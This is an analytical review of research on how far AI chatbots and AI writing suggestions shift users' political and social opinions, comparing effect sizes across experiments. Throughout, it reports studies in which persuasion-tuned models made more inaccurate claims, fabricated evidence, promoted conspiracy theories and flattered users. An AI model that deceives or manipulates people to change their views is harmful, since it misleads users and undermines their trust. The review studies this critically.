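The researchers also tested personalisation. They randomly gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5. If Ruth's chatbot had read her reasons before the conversation, it would probably have been only slightly more persuasive. But a chatbot without that information still learns her reasons as soon as she types them, so the experiment doesn't quite test whether answering her matters. A proper test would have to hold the content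 of the replies constant.

The argument that the amount of information matters is based on a count of claims. GPT-4o counted every checkable statement in the conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (a correlation of 0.87). Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the differences in persuasion between the study's conditions, and 75% for models whose developers did the final training.

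These last figures are correlations, because the study randomized the instruction each model received but not the number of claims it made. An instruction to use evidence might also make replies longer, clearer or more confident, and any of these could persuade people. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also very uncertain, with a range from 0.09 to 0.99, because the study compared only eight instructions.

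Another of the study's results suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. The researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open models, whose makers let other people retrain them, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. If the figure of 0.30 points per claim is right, the extra claims account for only about 0.35 points, and most of the gain must have come from something else.

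The chosen replies may have fitted better with what the person had just said, as the view predicts. They may also have been warmer or better written. Nobody measured these differences, but this result, more than any other in the study, allows for the possibility that answering people helps persuade them.

Similar arithmetic applies to the static message. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which would account for about 1.7 points of the difference even if the static message had contained none. With GPT-4o, conversations beat the static message by 2.94 points. This comparison is rough, since 5.6 is an average across all the models and GPT-4o may have made more claims than most. But it suggests that the number of facts only partly explains why conversations did better.

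| Result | Size | Randomised or correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation compared with a static message | 2.94 and 3.60 points more | Randomised, but time, information and format all changed together |
| Information prompt compared with the basic prompt | 10.60 and 8.34 points | Randomised, though the prompt may change more than the facts |
| Personalisation compared with none | 0.43 points more | Randomised |
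| Second model choosing each reply | 2.32 points more with open models | Randomised |
| Each extra claim | 0.30 points more | Correlation across prompts |
| Differences in persuasion explained by the number of claims | 44% | Correlation across conditions |

### Taking the facts away

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the role of facts another way, by forbidding the model to use them. This test was part of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a set of experiments on real elections. The study appeared in *Nature* the same week as the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the two share some authors.

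In the first experiment, conducted in the United States before the 2024 presidential election, researchers randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They measured preferences on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that after about six minutes, the Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. They estimate this was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. About a third of the effect remained after 41 days, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month.

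Opinions moved much further on a question people had thought about less. In a second experiment, 501 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, and support shifted by 10 to 23 points, depending on the subgroup. One subgroup had only 99 people, so the upper figure is imprecise.

Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This makes real-world effects harder to predict, but it also shows that people can change their views even when they know this. Ruth could therefore change her mind without mistaking the chatbot for a neutral source.

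The American experiment could not show that facts were responsible for the persuasion. In the published peer reviews of the manuscript, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee objected that the researchers had only observed which strategies went along with persuasion. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who reviewed the paper together, pointed out that the models had instructions to be polite and to rely on facts, so it was hardly surprising that they did.

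Experiments that Lin and colleagues ran before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland help answer this. In both countries, the researchers told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence and left others free to use them. The clearest result concerned Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader in Canada. The share of people who said they would vote for him rose by 7.20 percentage points among those who talked to a chatbot that supported him with facts, and by 2.46 points among those whose chatbot supported him without facts.

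The other results were less clear. For Mark Carney, Poilievre's opponent, the chatbots without facts did not do significantly worse. In Poland, the chatbots made people more likely to say they would vote for either of the two candidates, and again the instructions made no significant difference. The Polish experiment divided its participants among four kinds of instruction, so it may have missed a moderate effect. Vote choice also misses some changes in opinion, since someone can come to like a candidate more without switching to them. Even so, facts made a clear difference to vote choice for only one candidate out of four, which is weaker support for this view than the headlines suggest.

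The Polish results also include weak evidence that tailoring can matter. Among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the ordinary chatbot that backed him raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, while a version that did not personalise its arguments had essentially no effect. The same did not happen among supporters of his opponent, Karol Nawrocki, so this could easily be chance.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average,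 and the drop was still there two months later.

Answering the person ought to help most with conspiracy theories. Two people who think the moon landing was staged may have different reasons, and a general rebuttal may not address either set. A model with wide knowledge can respond to the particular photograph or document someone has in mind. But the experiment did not compare the conversations with a fixed rebuttal, so it could not show how much of the effect came from tailoring.

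The same researchers looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2025), by giving the chatbot different instructions for different groups. The conversations lost most of their effect when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. This result is stronger than the one from Canada, and it fits with the success of the information prompt. However, David Rand is an author of all these studies, so they are not fully independent of one another.

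### Whether the facts have to be true

If people change their minds because they learn something, it matters whether what they learn is true. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. These drops, like the gains in persuasion, come from randomised comparisons. A likely reason is that a model that has to make 25 factual claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

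The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, and found an average shift of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

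False claims do not seem to explain the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, although this result is only a correlation. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that, in the two election-season papers, AIs were equally persuasive whether they were telling the truth or lying.

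Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern. Nature Asia reports that the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though they were instructed to be truthful. In the American experiment, accuracy was not associated with persuasiveness.

In a more recent study from Costello's group, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. It raised belief about as much as it lowered it. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. So the truth has some advantage, because a model limited to accurate information has less material to support a false conclusion. People in a conversation, however, can't reliably tell whether the information they are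 getting is accurate.

This changes the informational explanation, because Ruth is responding to what looks like information. The invented study of eight-year-olds would probably have persuaded her just as well as a real one, since it answers exactly the doubt she raised and she can't check it during the chat.

Her response must then depend partly on whether she trusts the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested this with ChatGPT, which tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds. It was told to argue for the view most academic economists hold and not to make up evidence. It persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. Since people judge a chatbot's facts partly by what they think of the chatbot, the informational explanation can't be fully separated from the normative one.

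## The view that people respond to a chatbot as to another person

Suppose two tools give Ruth the same argument for standardised tests. One shows it in grey text after her cursor, and the other puts it in a message that begins "I can see how much you care about this". On the social view, which is the normative explanation applied to chatbots, the message should change her opinion more, because she reacts to it partly as she would to a considerate person. She may trust it more than the grey text, or feel more awkward about contradicting it.

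This view is the most direct reason to expect conversations to shift opinions more than writing suggestions do. Both tools can supply facts, and Ruth writes some of the words in both, but only the chat resembles dealing with another person. There is a good deal of evidence that people respond socially to machines, but much less that this response changes their opinions on public questions.

### Politeness to a desktop computer

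The theory behind the view dates from the early 1990s, when Clifford Nass and his collaborators argued that "computers are social actors". According to Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, they reasoned that people developed fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour because, for most of human evolution, only living creatures behaved socially. A computer that displays a social cue, such as praise, would set off the same reactions. Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves thought this was true of everyone, however much experience they had with computers.

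On this view, people can respond to a chatbot as they would to another person even when they know it is a computer. Nass and Moon argued in 2000 that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly, and they rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation. For example, someone could know that a chatbot has no feelings and still soften their reply to it.

People give kinder answers to someone who asks about their own performance than to a third party. The founding experiment, from 1994, tested whether people treat computers the same way. Students read 20 facts on a computer and took a test, and the computer then displayed their marks along with praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the computer on that same machine, and others on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with only ten students in each group. The students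 were apparently being polite to the computer, even though the program had no name and never used the word "I".

Nass, Fogg and Moon came closer to studying persuasion in *Can computers be teammates?* (1996). They had 56 students rank 12 items by their importance for surviving in a desert. A computer then showed each student comments on the items and a different ranking, which it generated from the student's own by a fixed rule so that everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. The researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work counted. Students who expected a shared evaluation moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. They also rated its information as better and friendlier, although both groups read the same comments.

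The experiment kept the facts constant and varied only the relationship, as a test of the social view should. But being evaluated together also gave students a practical reason to agree with the computer, since they might expect an assessor to mark down a pair who contradicted each other. The experiment also tested a weaker social cue by telling some students that they and the computer were both on the "blue team", which had no effect. A later review, *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, nevertheless lists sharing a team colour among the things that make people cooperate with a computer.

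Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people return favours to computers. A computer gave 76 people either useful or mediocre search results, and afterwards they could help a computer by comparing colours on a screen. People who had received useful results did 11.0 comparisons on average if they stayed at the same machine, but 5.9 if they moved to an identical one. After mediocre results, people who stayed made more mistakes than people who moved, which the researchers called retaliation. If the same holds for chatbots, a social response can also make an unhelpful chatbot less persuasive.

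The experiment most obviously relevant to today's chatbots is about flattery. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) gave 41 people one of three kinds of feedback during a cooperative task with a computer. They later wrote that people respond to flattery from computers much as they do to flattery from other people. Users prefer computers that flatter them, according to the review of web-based interventions, but this preference does not mean that they adopt the computers' opinions.

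### How well the early findings have held up

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines (d = -0.03). The sample was large enough to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5) reliably, so an effect as large as the original one would almost certainly have shown up. The study could have missed a small effect, which would still matter here because writing suggestions themselves shift opinions by only about d = 0.2. Heyselaar also points out that people now expect computers to share data, so some participants may have been polite on both machines.

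Other attempts to find the effect, with robots, voice assistants and chatbots, have had mixed results. Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, which reported an experiment with text conversation, was an early challenge to the idea that people behave similarly with computer programs and with people.

Heyselaar suspects that the effect depends on novelty. In the early 1990s, people had hardly ever seen a computer behave socially. In a more recent study, people who talked with a chatbot over three weeks found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation. Heyselaar accepts that chatbots are still new enough to prompt social responses, but if novelty is the explanation, their social influence should fade as people get used to them. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* builds on this argument and suggests that the theory should apply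 to chatbots because they are still emerging and offer richer social cues than a desktop computer did. That is reasonable, but the failed replication does not test it because it was deliberately run on a desktop computer.

*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, in which people may start by treating a machine like a person and gradually learn habits specific to machines. For example, someone might be polite to their first chatbot and curt with their tenth, or learn to trust chatbots in a way they would never trust a stranger.

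### When people see human traits in a machine

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) explains anthropomorphism with three factors, and this theory helps predict who will respond socially and when.

One factor that can lead people to respond to a chatbot as to another person is the knowledge that comes to mind. Ruth knows far more about people than about language models, so when a chatbot writes "I see your point", she interprets it using what she knows about people. Another factor is the need to understand and predict what the chatbot does. If it does something unexpected, she can more easily suppose that it wants something than work out what the software is doing. The last is the need for company, which should make lonely people more likely to see a chatbot as a companion.

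All three give a chatbot an advantage over a writing assistant. When the assistant suggests half a sentence in grey text, the suggestion seems more like Ruth's own prose than like a speaker. She has little need to guess at its motives, and it doesn't keep her company.

Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, applied the theory to 35 studies. They connect human-like personas with knowledge of people, adaptive help with the need to understand, and supportive companionship with the need for company. They conclude that coherent conversation is enough to prompt anthropomorphism, even without a human appearance. All the studies concerned people under 18, so this conclusion may not carry over to adults. Jayathilake and Ma also cite research in which people who used a text chatbot more often saw it as more human-like, the reverse of what Heyselaar's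 novelty explanation would suggest. But people who find a chatbot human-like may use it more for that reason.

The two theories differ on whether a social response involves seeing human traits in the machine, though less than they used to. Nass and his collaborators thought of anthropomorphism as a conscious belief. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, call it automatic and unconscious, even in people with advanced technical expertise. *The Embodied Hijack* describes people who agree that language models understand nothing but still treat them as if they do. So the participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's persuasion experiment could have responded socially even though nearly all of them knew they were talking to an AI.

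### The cues in a chat window

A chatbot can display many social cues at once. The table gives the route by which each is supposed to change an opinion.

| Cue | What Ruth might see | Supposed route |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | A reply to each of her messages | She senses a partner, and politeness makes it awkward to keep disagreeing |
| First-person language | "I think tests are fairer" | She treats the text as somebody's view and may defer to it |
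| Name | "Maya" at the top of the window | She has a particular source to trust and return to |
| Expressed feelings | "It worries me when able children get overlooked" | She likes it more and avoids seeming callous |
| Memory | A mention of the exam her son sat last month | She feels known, and tells it more |
| Typing delay | Three dots for a few seconds | She infers thought or effort, and repays it with attention |
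| Empathy | "That sounds like a hard morning for him" | She becomes less suspicious and discloses more |
| Praise | "That's a sharp observation" | She returns the favour by conceding a point |

Some of these routes are better supported than others, and the one for typing delays is close to guesswork. Taking turns may be the most important cue, since *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* cites B. J. Fogg's view that interactive language is among the strongest triggers of social responses. Almost every chatbot uses first-person language. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* objects even to "I'm sorry" because it implies an inner life that current models lack.

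Some evidence links seeing a chatbot as human-like to self-disclosure. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, includes a survey of users of Replika, a companion app. Users who perceived more human-likeness and social presence also tended to disclose more and have deeper relationships with the chatbot. But disclosure may change opinions for reasons that are not social. If Ruth reveals that her real worry is her son's nerves, the chatbot can choose facts about nerves and persuade her in the way the informational explanation describes.

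Trust is the most plausible way this response could shift opinions, because it could make the same facts more convincing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report from Google DeepMind, notes that users tend to trust human-like conversational AI and become attached to it, and warns that both can leave them open to manipulation. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* compares an AI health adviser that has many human-like cues with one that has few. Participants are told that both are AI. In the paper's model, the cues increase the sense of social presence, which makes the adviser more credible and, in turn, more trusted. But because the experiment changes the cues as a package, it cannot show which of them matter.

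Adding more human-like cues may not always help. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* reports that human-likeness improves people's responses on average but can cause unease when designers overdo it. Expressions of feeling seem most likely to cause this unease. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the Google chatbot LaMDA, which in 2022 produced text expressing a fear of being turned off that fascinated and disturbed the public.

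Writing suggestions lack most of these cues. According to the paper on social anxiety, people respond socially to a machine only if it has enough social cues and they also see it as the source of a message, rather than as a channel for information. When Ruth presses Tab, the suggested words become part of her own post, and she may not think of them as having another source. The tool in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment had one human-like cue, its letter-by-letter typing, but its users gave no sign of feeling obliged to go along with it.

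### Human-like chatbots in recent theory

In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, Peter, Riemer and West (2025) argue that language models have changed the problem of anthropomorphism, which used to mean that a user wrongly saw human qualities in a machine. They argue that now that the systems converse in a human-like way, telling people to resist anthropomorphism will work less and less. They call the attraction of such systems "anthropomorphic seduction".

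Their article appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as a perspective, which argues for a position. In a version for general readers, *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (2025), they call it a meta-analysis and list some of the research behind it. GPT-4 has outperformed people at writing persuasively and empathetically, and language models are good at role play and at inferring what people believe and intend. They also pass the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that judges took models given the right prompts to be human as often as they did actual people.

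This is good evidence that chatbots can imitate people, but weak evidence that the imitation is what persuades. The judges in a Turing test do not know which partner is the machine, whereas Ruth knows that she is using a chatbot. A model may also write persuasively because it has better arguments. One of the article's own examples suggests this. Anthropic found its Claude 3 model most persuasive when it could make things up, which affects the content of the messages rather than their warmth.

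The other claims by Peter and her co-authors are predictions. They expect manipulation at scale, and imagine a trusted AI companion that casually recommends products. In a May 2025 University of Sydney statement, *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators*, they said that the next two years would probably be crucial for regulation, because companies were under growing commercial pressure to make chatbots more engaging. These worries are sensible, but they depend on the causal claim, which the evidence has not settled.

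Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, offer a model that is easier to test. It divides the information available to a chatbot into information about itself (its role and personality), the user, and the situation. In the model, this information shapes what the chatbot writes, which shapes what people think of the chatbot and of its message. Together, these attitudes determine whether people change their minds.

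In a first test, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment decisions with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers varied its instructions and measured how far people reallocated resources as it recommended. Giving the chatbot information about the user or the situation made it more persuasive, but a prompt giving it an extraverted, assertive and conscientious personality had no significant effect. This is some evidence against the social view, because the personality prompt was the most purely social of the three manipulations. Vonschallen and colleagues note that it was also the weakest of the three and that the study was small, and they call the test preliminary.

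Another of their findings fits the view better. The extra persuasion seemed to work mainly through people's attitudes to the chatbot, which affected their attitudes to the message. However, the researchers did not assign those attitudes at random, and people may well like an adviser more because the advice was good.

### What the social view predicts

If the view is right, removing a chatbot's persona or praise while keeping its facts should shrink the opinion shift. Adding a persona or praise to a writing assistant should enlarge the shift, even if the suggestions stay the same. The informational explanation predicts no difference in either case, unless these cues change how much people read or believe. The behavioural explanation also predicts no difference, as long as people write the same things.

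It is hard to remove only the social part of a chatbot conversation. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) checks chatbot replies for nine human-like cues, including empathy, validation, emotions and a personal history, so a chatbot with no name may still show many of them. A chatbot can also stop praising users but still agree with them.

The two theories also differ on how much a chatbot's humanlike cues should matter. The computer in the 1994 experiment had no name, feelings or "I", so if Nass and his collaborators were right, a plain chatbot that takes turns might keep most of its social influence. A persona experiment that found no effect would then count more against Epley and colleagues' theory than against Nass and his collaborators'. Epley and colleagues' theory also predicts that the cues should matter more for some people, so a friendly persona presenting the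 same facts should add more to the opinion shift among lonely people.

If Ruth is only being polite, she should report a larger shift when the chatbot asks for her opinion than when a separate survey does, and little of that shift should remain a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so any social influence on lasting opinions probably works through trust in what the chatbot told people rather than through politeness.

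The desert experiment could be adapted into a simple test for writing assistants. Researchers could tell some writers that they and the assistant will be rated jointly on the finished post, and tell others that only their own work counts. Both groups would use the same slanted assistant. If the social view is right, the writers who expect a joint rating should end up closer to the assistant's position.

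## How the two effects compare on one scale

Any of the three explanations could account for a difference between the two tools, but none is evidence that a difference exists. A direct test would randomly assign people to use either writing suggestions or a chatbot, with the same model, slant and issue, and then ask for their opinions. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. This is the central gap in the evidence, because every other comparison has to combine results from different people who answered different questions.

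### Experiments that come close

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of tool in one experiment in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*. They divided 680 people in the United States into discussion groups of five and randomly gave each group one of four AI tools or none. One tool was a chat assistant, and another suggested replies to other people's comments. Each group discussed cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats and universal basic income for ten minutes each.

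To study the quality of the discussion, the researchers measured whether people thought AI would make them more likely to take part, how long their comments were, how evenly group members contributed, and how they rated and reacted to one another's comments. Both tools made comments longer, and groups with the chat assistant found the comments less informative than the control group did. None of these outcomes shows whether anyone changed their mind about basic income.

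Even with an extra survey question, this study would not have been the missing test. The tools had no common slant, since the suggested replies came in agreeing, neutral and disagreeing versions, and people chose the agreeing ones 49% of the time. Five people in a discussion also influence one another, which makes the AI's effect harder to isolate.

People who design writing software have also compared the two interfaces, but to find out which is the better tool. *Script&Shift* (2025) randomly assigned 28 writers to AI help inside the text and 28 to a chat window beside it. With groups of that size, a study can reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.75 or larger, which is more than three times the effect that suggestions had on opinions about social media.

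*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies and found no significant difference between conversations and single messages. However, it compared AI with human persuaders in the same format, so if conversation made both equally more persuasive, the benefit would cancel out. The review also had only 12 estimates, five of them from conversations, and none concerned writing suggestions.

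### Half a point out of five and ten points out of 100

Science News reports that AI writing suggestions about standardised tests shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That scale spans four points, so the shift was nearly 12.5% of the range. Separately, in the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversations with GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 10.5 points out of 100, and conversations with GPT-4o shifted them by 8.6 or 11.8 points, depending on the version.

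These figures show no advantage for conversation, but the studies behind them differ in so many ways besides the interface that this comparison could miss a large advantage for either tool.

The choice of issue probably matters most. Lin and colleagues' chatbots had more than twice as much effect on support for legalising psychedelics as on likely Trump voters' preferences. If the issue makes that much difference, a chatbot arguing for standardised tests might have shifted opinions by five points or by twenty. Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first ten issues partly because initial support was moderate, which left people room to move, but opinions may still shift more easily on some of those issues than on others.

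Country also matters. The people who wrote about standardised tests were a different sample from those who had the political conversations, which all took place in the UK. According to AEI, an American think tank, chatbots that supported election candidates had larger effects in Canada and Poland than in the United States.

The models also differed, since GPT-3.5 wrote the suggestions about tests and newer models held the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training computation adds 1.59 points to a conversation's effect. By the estimates they use, GPT-4o took about 15 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so a chat with the older model might shift opinions by about 1.9 points less. This adjustment would put suggestions slightly ahead, but it is rough, because the link between computation and persuasion did not hold reliably among models that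 commercial developers had finished training.

Researchers have no common unit for the strength of a slant. Both teams deliberately gave their tools a strong one. Without instructions to take a side, both kinds of tool tend to drift towards the user's view. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), chatbots discussing an issue with people moved 1.2 points on a five-point scale towards the opposite side, while the people barely moved. Everyday chatbots and autocomplete may therefore push much less steadily than versions told to persuade.

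The control groups also did different things. In the writing experiments, they still thought the issue through. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study and in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they talked about something nonpolitical. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), they watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. With controls like these, any opinion change that comes from thinking about the issue for several minutes counts as part of the chatbot's effect.

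The choice of control group can make a chatbot's effect disappear. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) compared biased chatbots with a neutral one that discussed the same topics. On topics that liberals were expected to support, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction, and the liberal-biased chatbot had no further effect. Both would probably have looked persuasive compared with a control group that used no chatbot.

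### The same comparison in standard deviations

Dividing each shift by the spread of answers removes one of these problems. A five-point scale offers only a few widely spaced answers, so a shift of the same share of the range can be smaller relative to the spread.

In the control group of the social media experiment, 35% of people said social media is good for society, 33% said it is not and the rest were undecided. If these answers score 1, -1 and 0, their standard deviation is about 0.82. Jakesch and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant, which is a shift of 0.22 × 0.82 = 0.18 points, or 9% of the range from -1 to 1. This is close to the figure for a conversation with GPT-4o. But on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 9% of the range is d = 0.36, because the answers are less spread out relative to the range.

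The standard deviations for the other experiments have to be estimated. The table uses an assumed range of 1.0 to 1.4 for the five-point scale. For the conversations, it uses about 25, the figure implied by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results.

| Experiment | Share of the scale | d | Source of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions about social media | 8% to 9% | 0.19 to 0.22 | Reported |
| Suggestions about standardised tests | Nearly 12.5% | 0.36 to 0.50 | Assumed spread |
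| Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 8.6% to 11.8% | 0.34 to 0.47 | Borrowed spread |

On this scale, conversations look about twice as strong as the suggestions about social media, and about as strong as the suggestions about tests. If the true standard deviation in the conversations were 30, the range of their effects would fall to between 0.29 and 0.39. The two writing experiments differ from each other about as much as the conversations differ from the weaker one. Both experiments used suggestions at the cursor, so the interface can't explain the difference between them. It must come from the topic, the model or the way the researchers asked for opinions, along with some chance. Any of these could also create or hide a difference between suggestions and chat.

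### Using static text as a bridge

When trials have compared two drugs with the same third treatment but not with each other, medical researchers can still compare them indirectly. Static text could play the part of the third treatment here, since the standardised testing experiment included a list of arguments and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments included a 200-word message. The calculation is:

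advantage of chat = (chat − static text) − (suggestions − static text)

If the static texts are equivalent, they cancel out and leave the difference between chat and suggestions. The control groups also cancel out, as does anything that raises every result in one experiment by the same amount, such as an easy topic.

The first bracket is 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. The second is harder to fill in because Dolan does not say how much more the suggestions shifted opinions than the list did. Chat has the larger effect only if that difference is less than about 3 to 3.6 points out of 100, which is 0.12 to 0.14 of a point on the five-point scale. Since the suggestions produced a shift of nearly half a point, the list alone would have to have produced roughly three-quarters of that shift.

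The list may have done that well, but nothing in the coverage of the experiment suggests it did. Hackenburg and colleagues' static messages had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. If the list also had two-thirds of the suggestions' effect, suggestions would beat it by about 4 points and come out ahead of chat by roughly one point. If the list had 80% of their effect, chat would be ahead by roughly one point. Chance error could easily exceed a difference this small. If each bracket had a margin of error of plus or minus 2 points, an invented figure, the margin on the final answer would be about 2.8 points, because the errors in both brackets affect it.

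The method also depends on the static texts being equally persuasive, but a list and an essay may well not be. An essay can connect its arguments and answer an obvious objection, while a list leaves that to the reader. GPT-3.5 wrote the list, and more capable models wrote the essays. If the list was less persuasive, suggestions were compared with a weaker text, and the calculation overstates their effect relative to that of conversations.

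The calculation could instead understate the effect of suggestions. People who read the list then wrote their own essay, and may have persuaded themselves by using its arguments. People who read the 200-word message went straight to the survey questions. If writing strengthened the list's effect, suggestions were compared with a higher baseline.

It must also be true that each tool's lead over static text would stay the same if the two experiments swapped topics, countries and models. This is doubtful, since chat's lead varies a good deal even among experiments on chat:

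- In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, people who chatted changed their answers by 0.122 of a point more than people who read static statements. This is about 3 points out of 100, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found with GPT-4o. But the uncertainty runs from about 5 points in favour of the static text to 12 in favour of chat, and the measure counts movement in either direction.
- *Tailored Truths* (2025) describes mixed results. A model that debated people using personalised arguments did worse than static arguments, and two other versions did about as well as them. Only a version with a mixed approach was consistently better.
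- The lead that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had almost disappeared after a month, and nobody has a matching figure for suggestions.

The indirect comparison is better in principle than the simple conversion because it leaves the control groups out of the calculation, but it gives no clear winner either. Writing suggestions also beat a fixed text, so if the fixed texts are even roughly comparable, chat's lead over one cannot be treated as a lead over suggestions.

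### One exposure and total influence

All these figures describe a single session, and sessions differ in length. Bhat and colleagues found that the median person with AI help spent 213 seconds writing about social media, while the conversations averaged nine minutes. Dividing d by the time gives about 0.06 a minute for suggestions (0.2 over three and a half minutes) and 0.04 for conversation (0.4 over nine). People don't change their minds at a steady rate, so these numbers can't be used to predict the effect of a longer session. But they show that part of a conversation's effect may come from its greater length.

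A tool with a small effect per session can have the larger total influence if people use it more. Suppose, in an invented example, that Ruth's local forum has 1,000 members. In one month, each member writes 40 messages with a slanted writing assistant. Two of those messages are about school tests, and each of the two shifts the writer's opinion by 2 points. In the same month, 100 members each discuss tests once with a slanted chatbot, which shifts their opinions by 10 points.

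The suggestions produce 1,000 × 2 × 2 = 4,000 points of change, an average of 4 per member. The chatbot produces 100 × 10 = 1,000 points, an average of 1 per member, even though each conversation has five times the effect of each message. These totals depend on the assumptions. If the second message adds nothing, the suggestions' total falls to 2,000. If 400 members talk to the chatbot instead of 100, its total rises to 4,000.

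There are few measurements of these quantities. In Møller and colleagues' experiment, 94% of people with the chat assistant used it at least once, compared with 64% of those with suggested replies. But people who used suggested replies chose about 14 each, while chat users sent about eight messages each. Everyone in the experiment had a tool and a topic to discuss, so these counts are weak evidence of how often people would use either tool at home.

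Both tools have limited reach on political topics. Most messages that people write with autocomplete have nothing to do with politics, and Bhat and colleagues note that the makers of most commercial systems claim to avoid openly political content, though even apparently neutral models produce some framings more often than others. With chatbots, the difficulty is getting people to discuss politics at all. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants went on for seven turns when they could have stopped after two without losing their fee, but the researchers doubt that many people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

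People may also have less to argue about when they use a chatbot to look things up. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, participants used 81% of first questions to ask what the topic was. Someone who only asks for a definition will hear less of a chatbot's case than someone who debates it for nine minutes, but may be less wary of being persuaded.

Unlike a private conversation, writing suggestions can directly influence people other than the user because, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, other people read what someone has written with a model. If Ruth accepts half a sentence in favour of tests and posts it, everyone on the forum sees the argument under her name, including members who have never used the assistant.

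## Whether dialogue adds anything when content and intent are held constant

A chatbot can reply to Ruth and a writing assistant can't. But a chatbot instructed to persuade usually also has room for more facts than a phrase at the cursor or a short leaflet, so its persuasiveness may not come from the exchange itself. To test whether turn-taking matters, researchers would have to give everyone the same facts about standardised tests, with the same intent to persuade, and vary only whether people can answer back.

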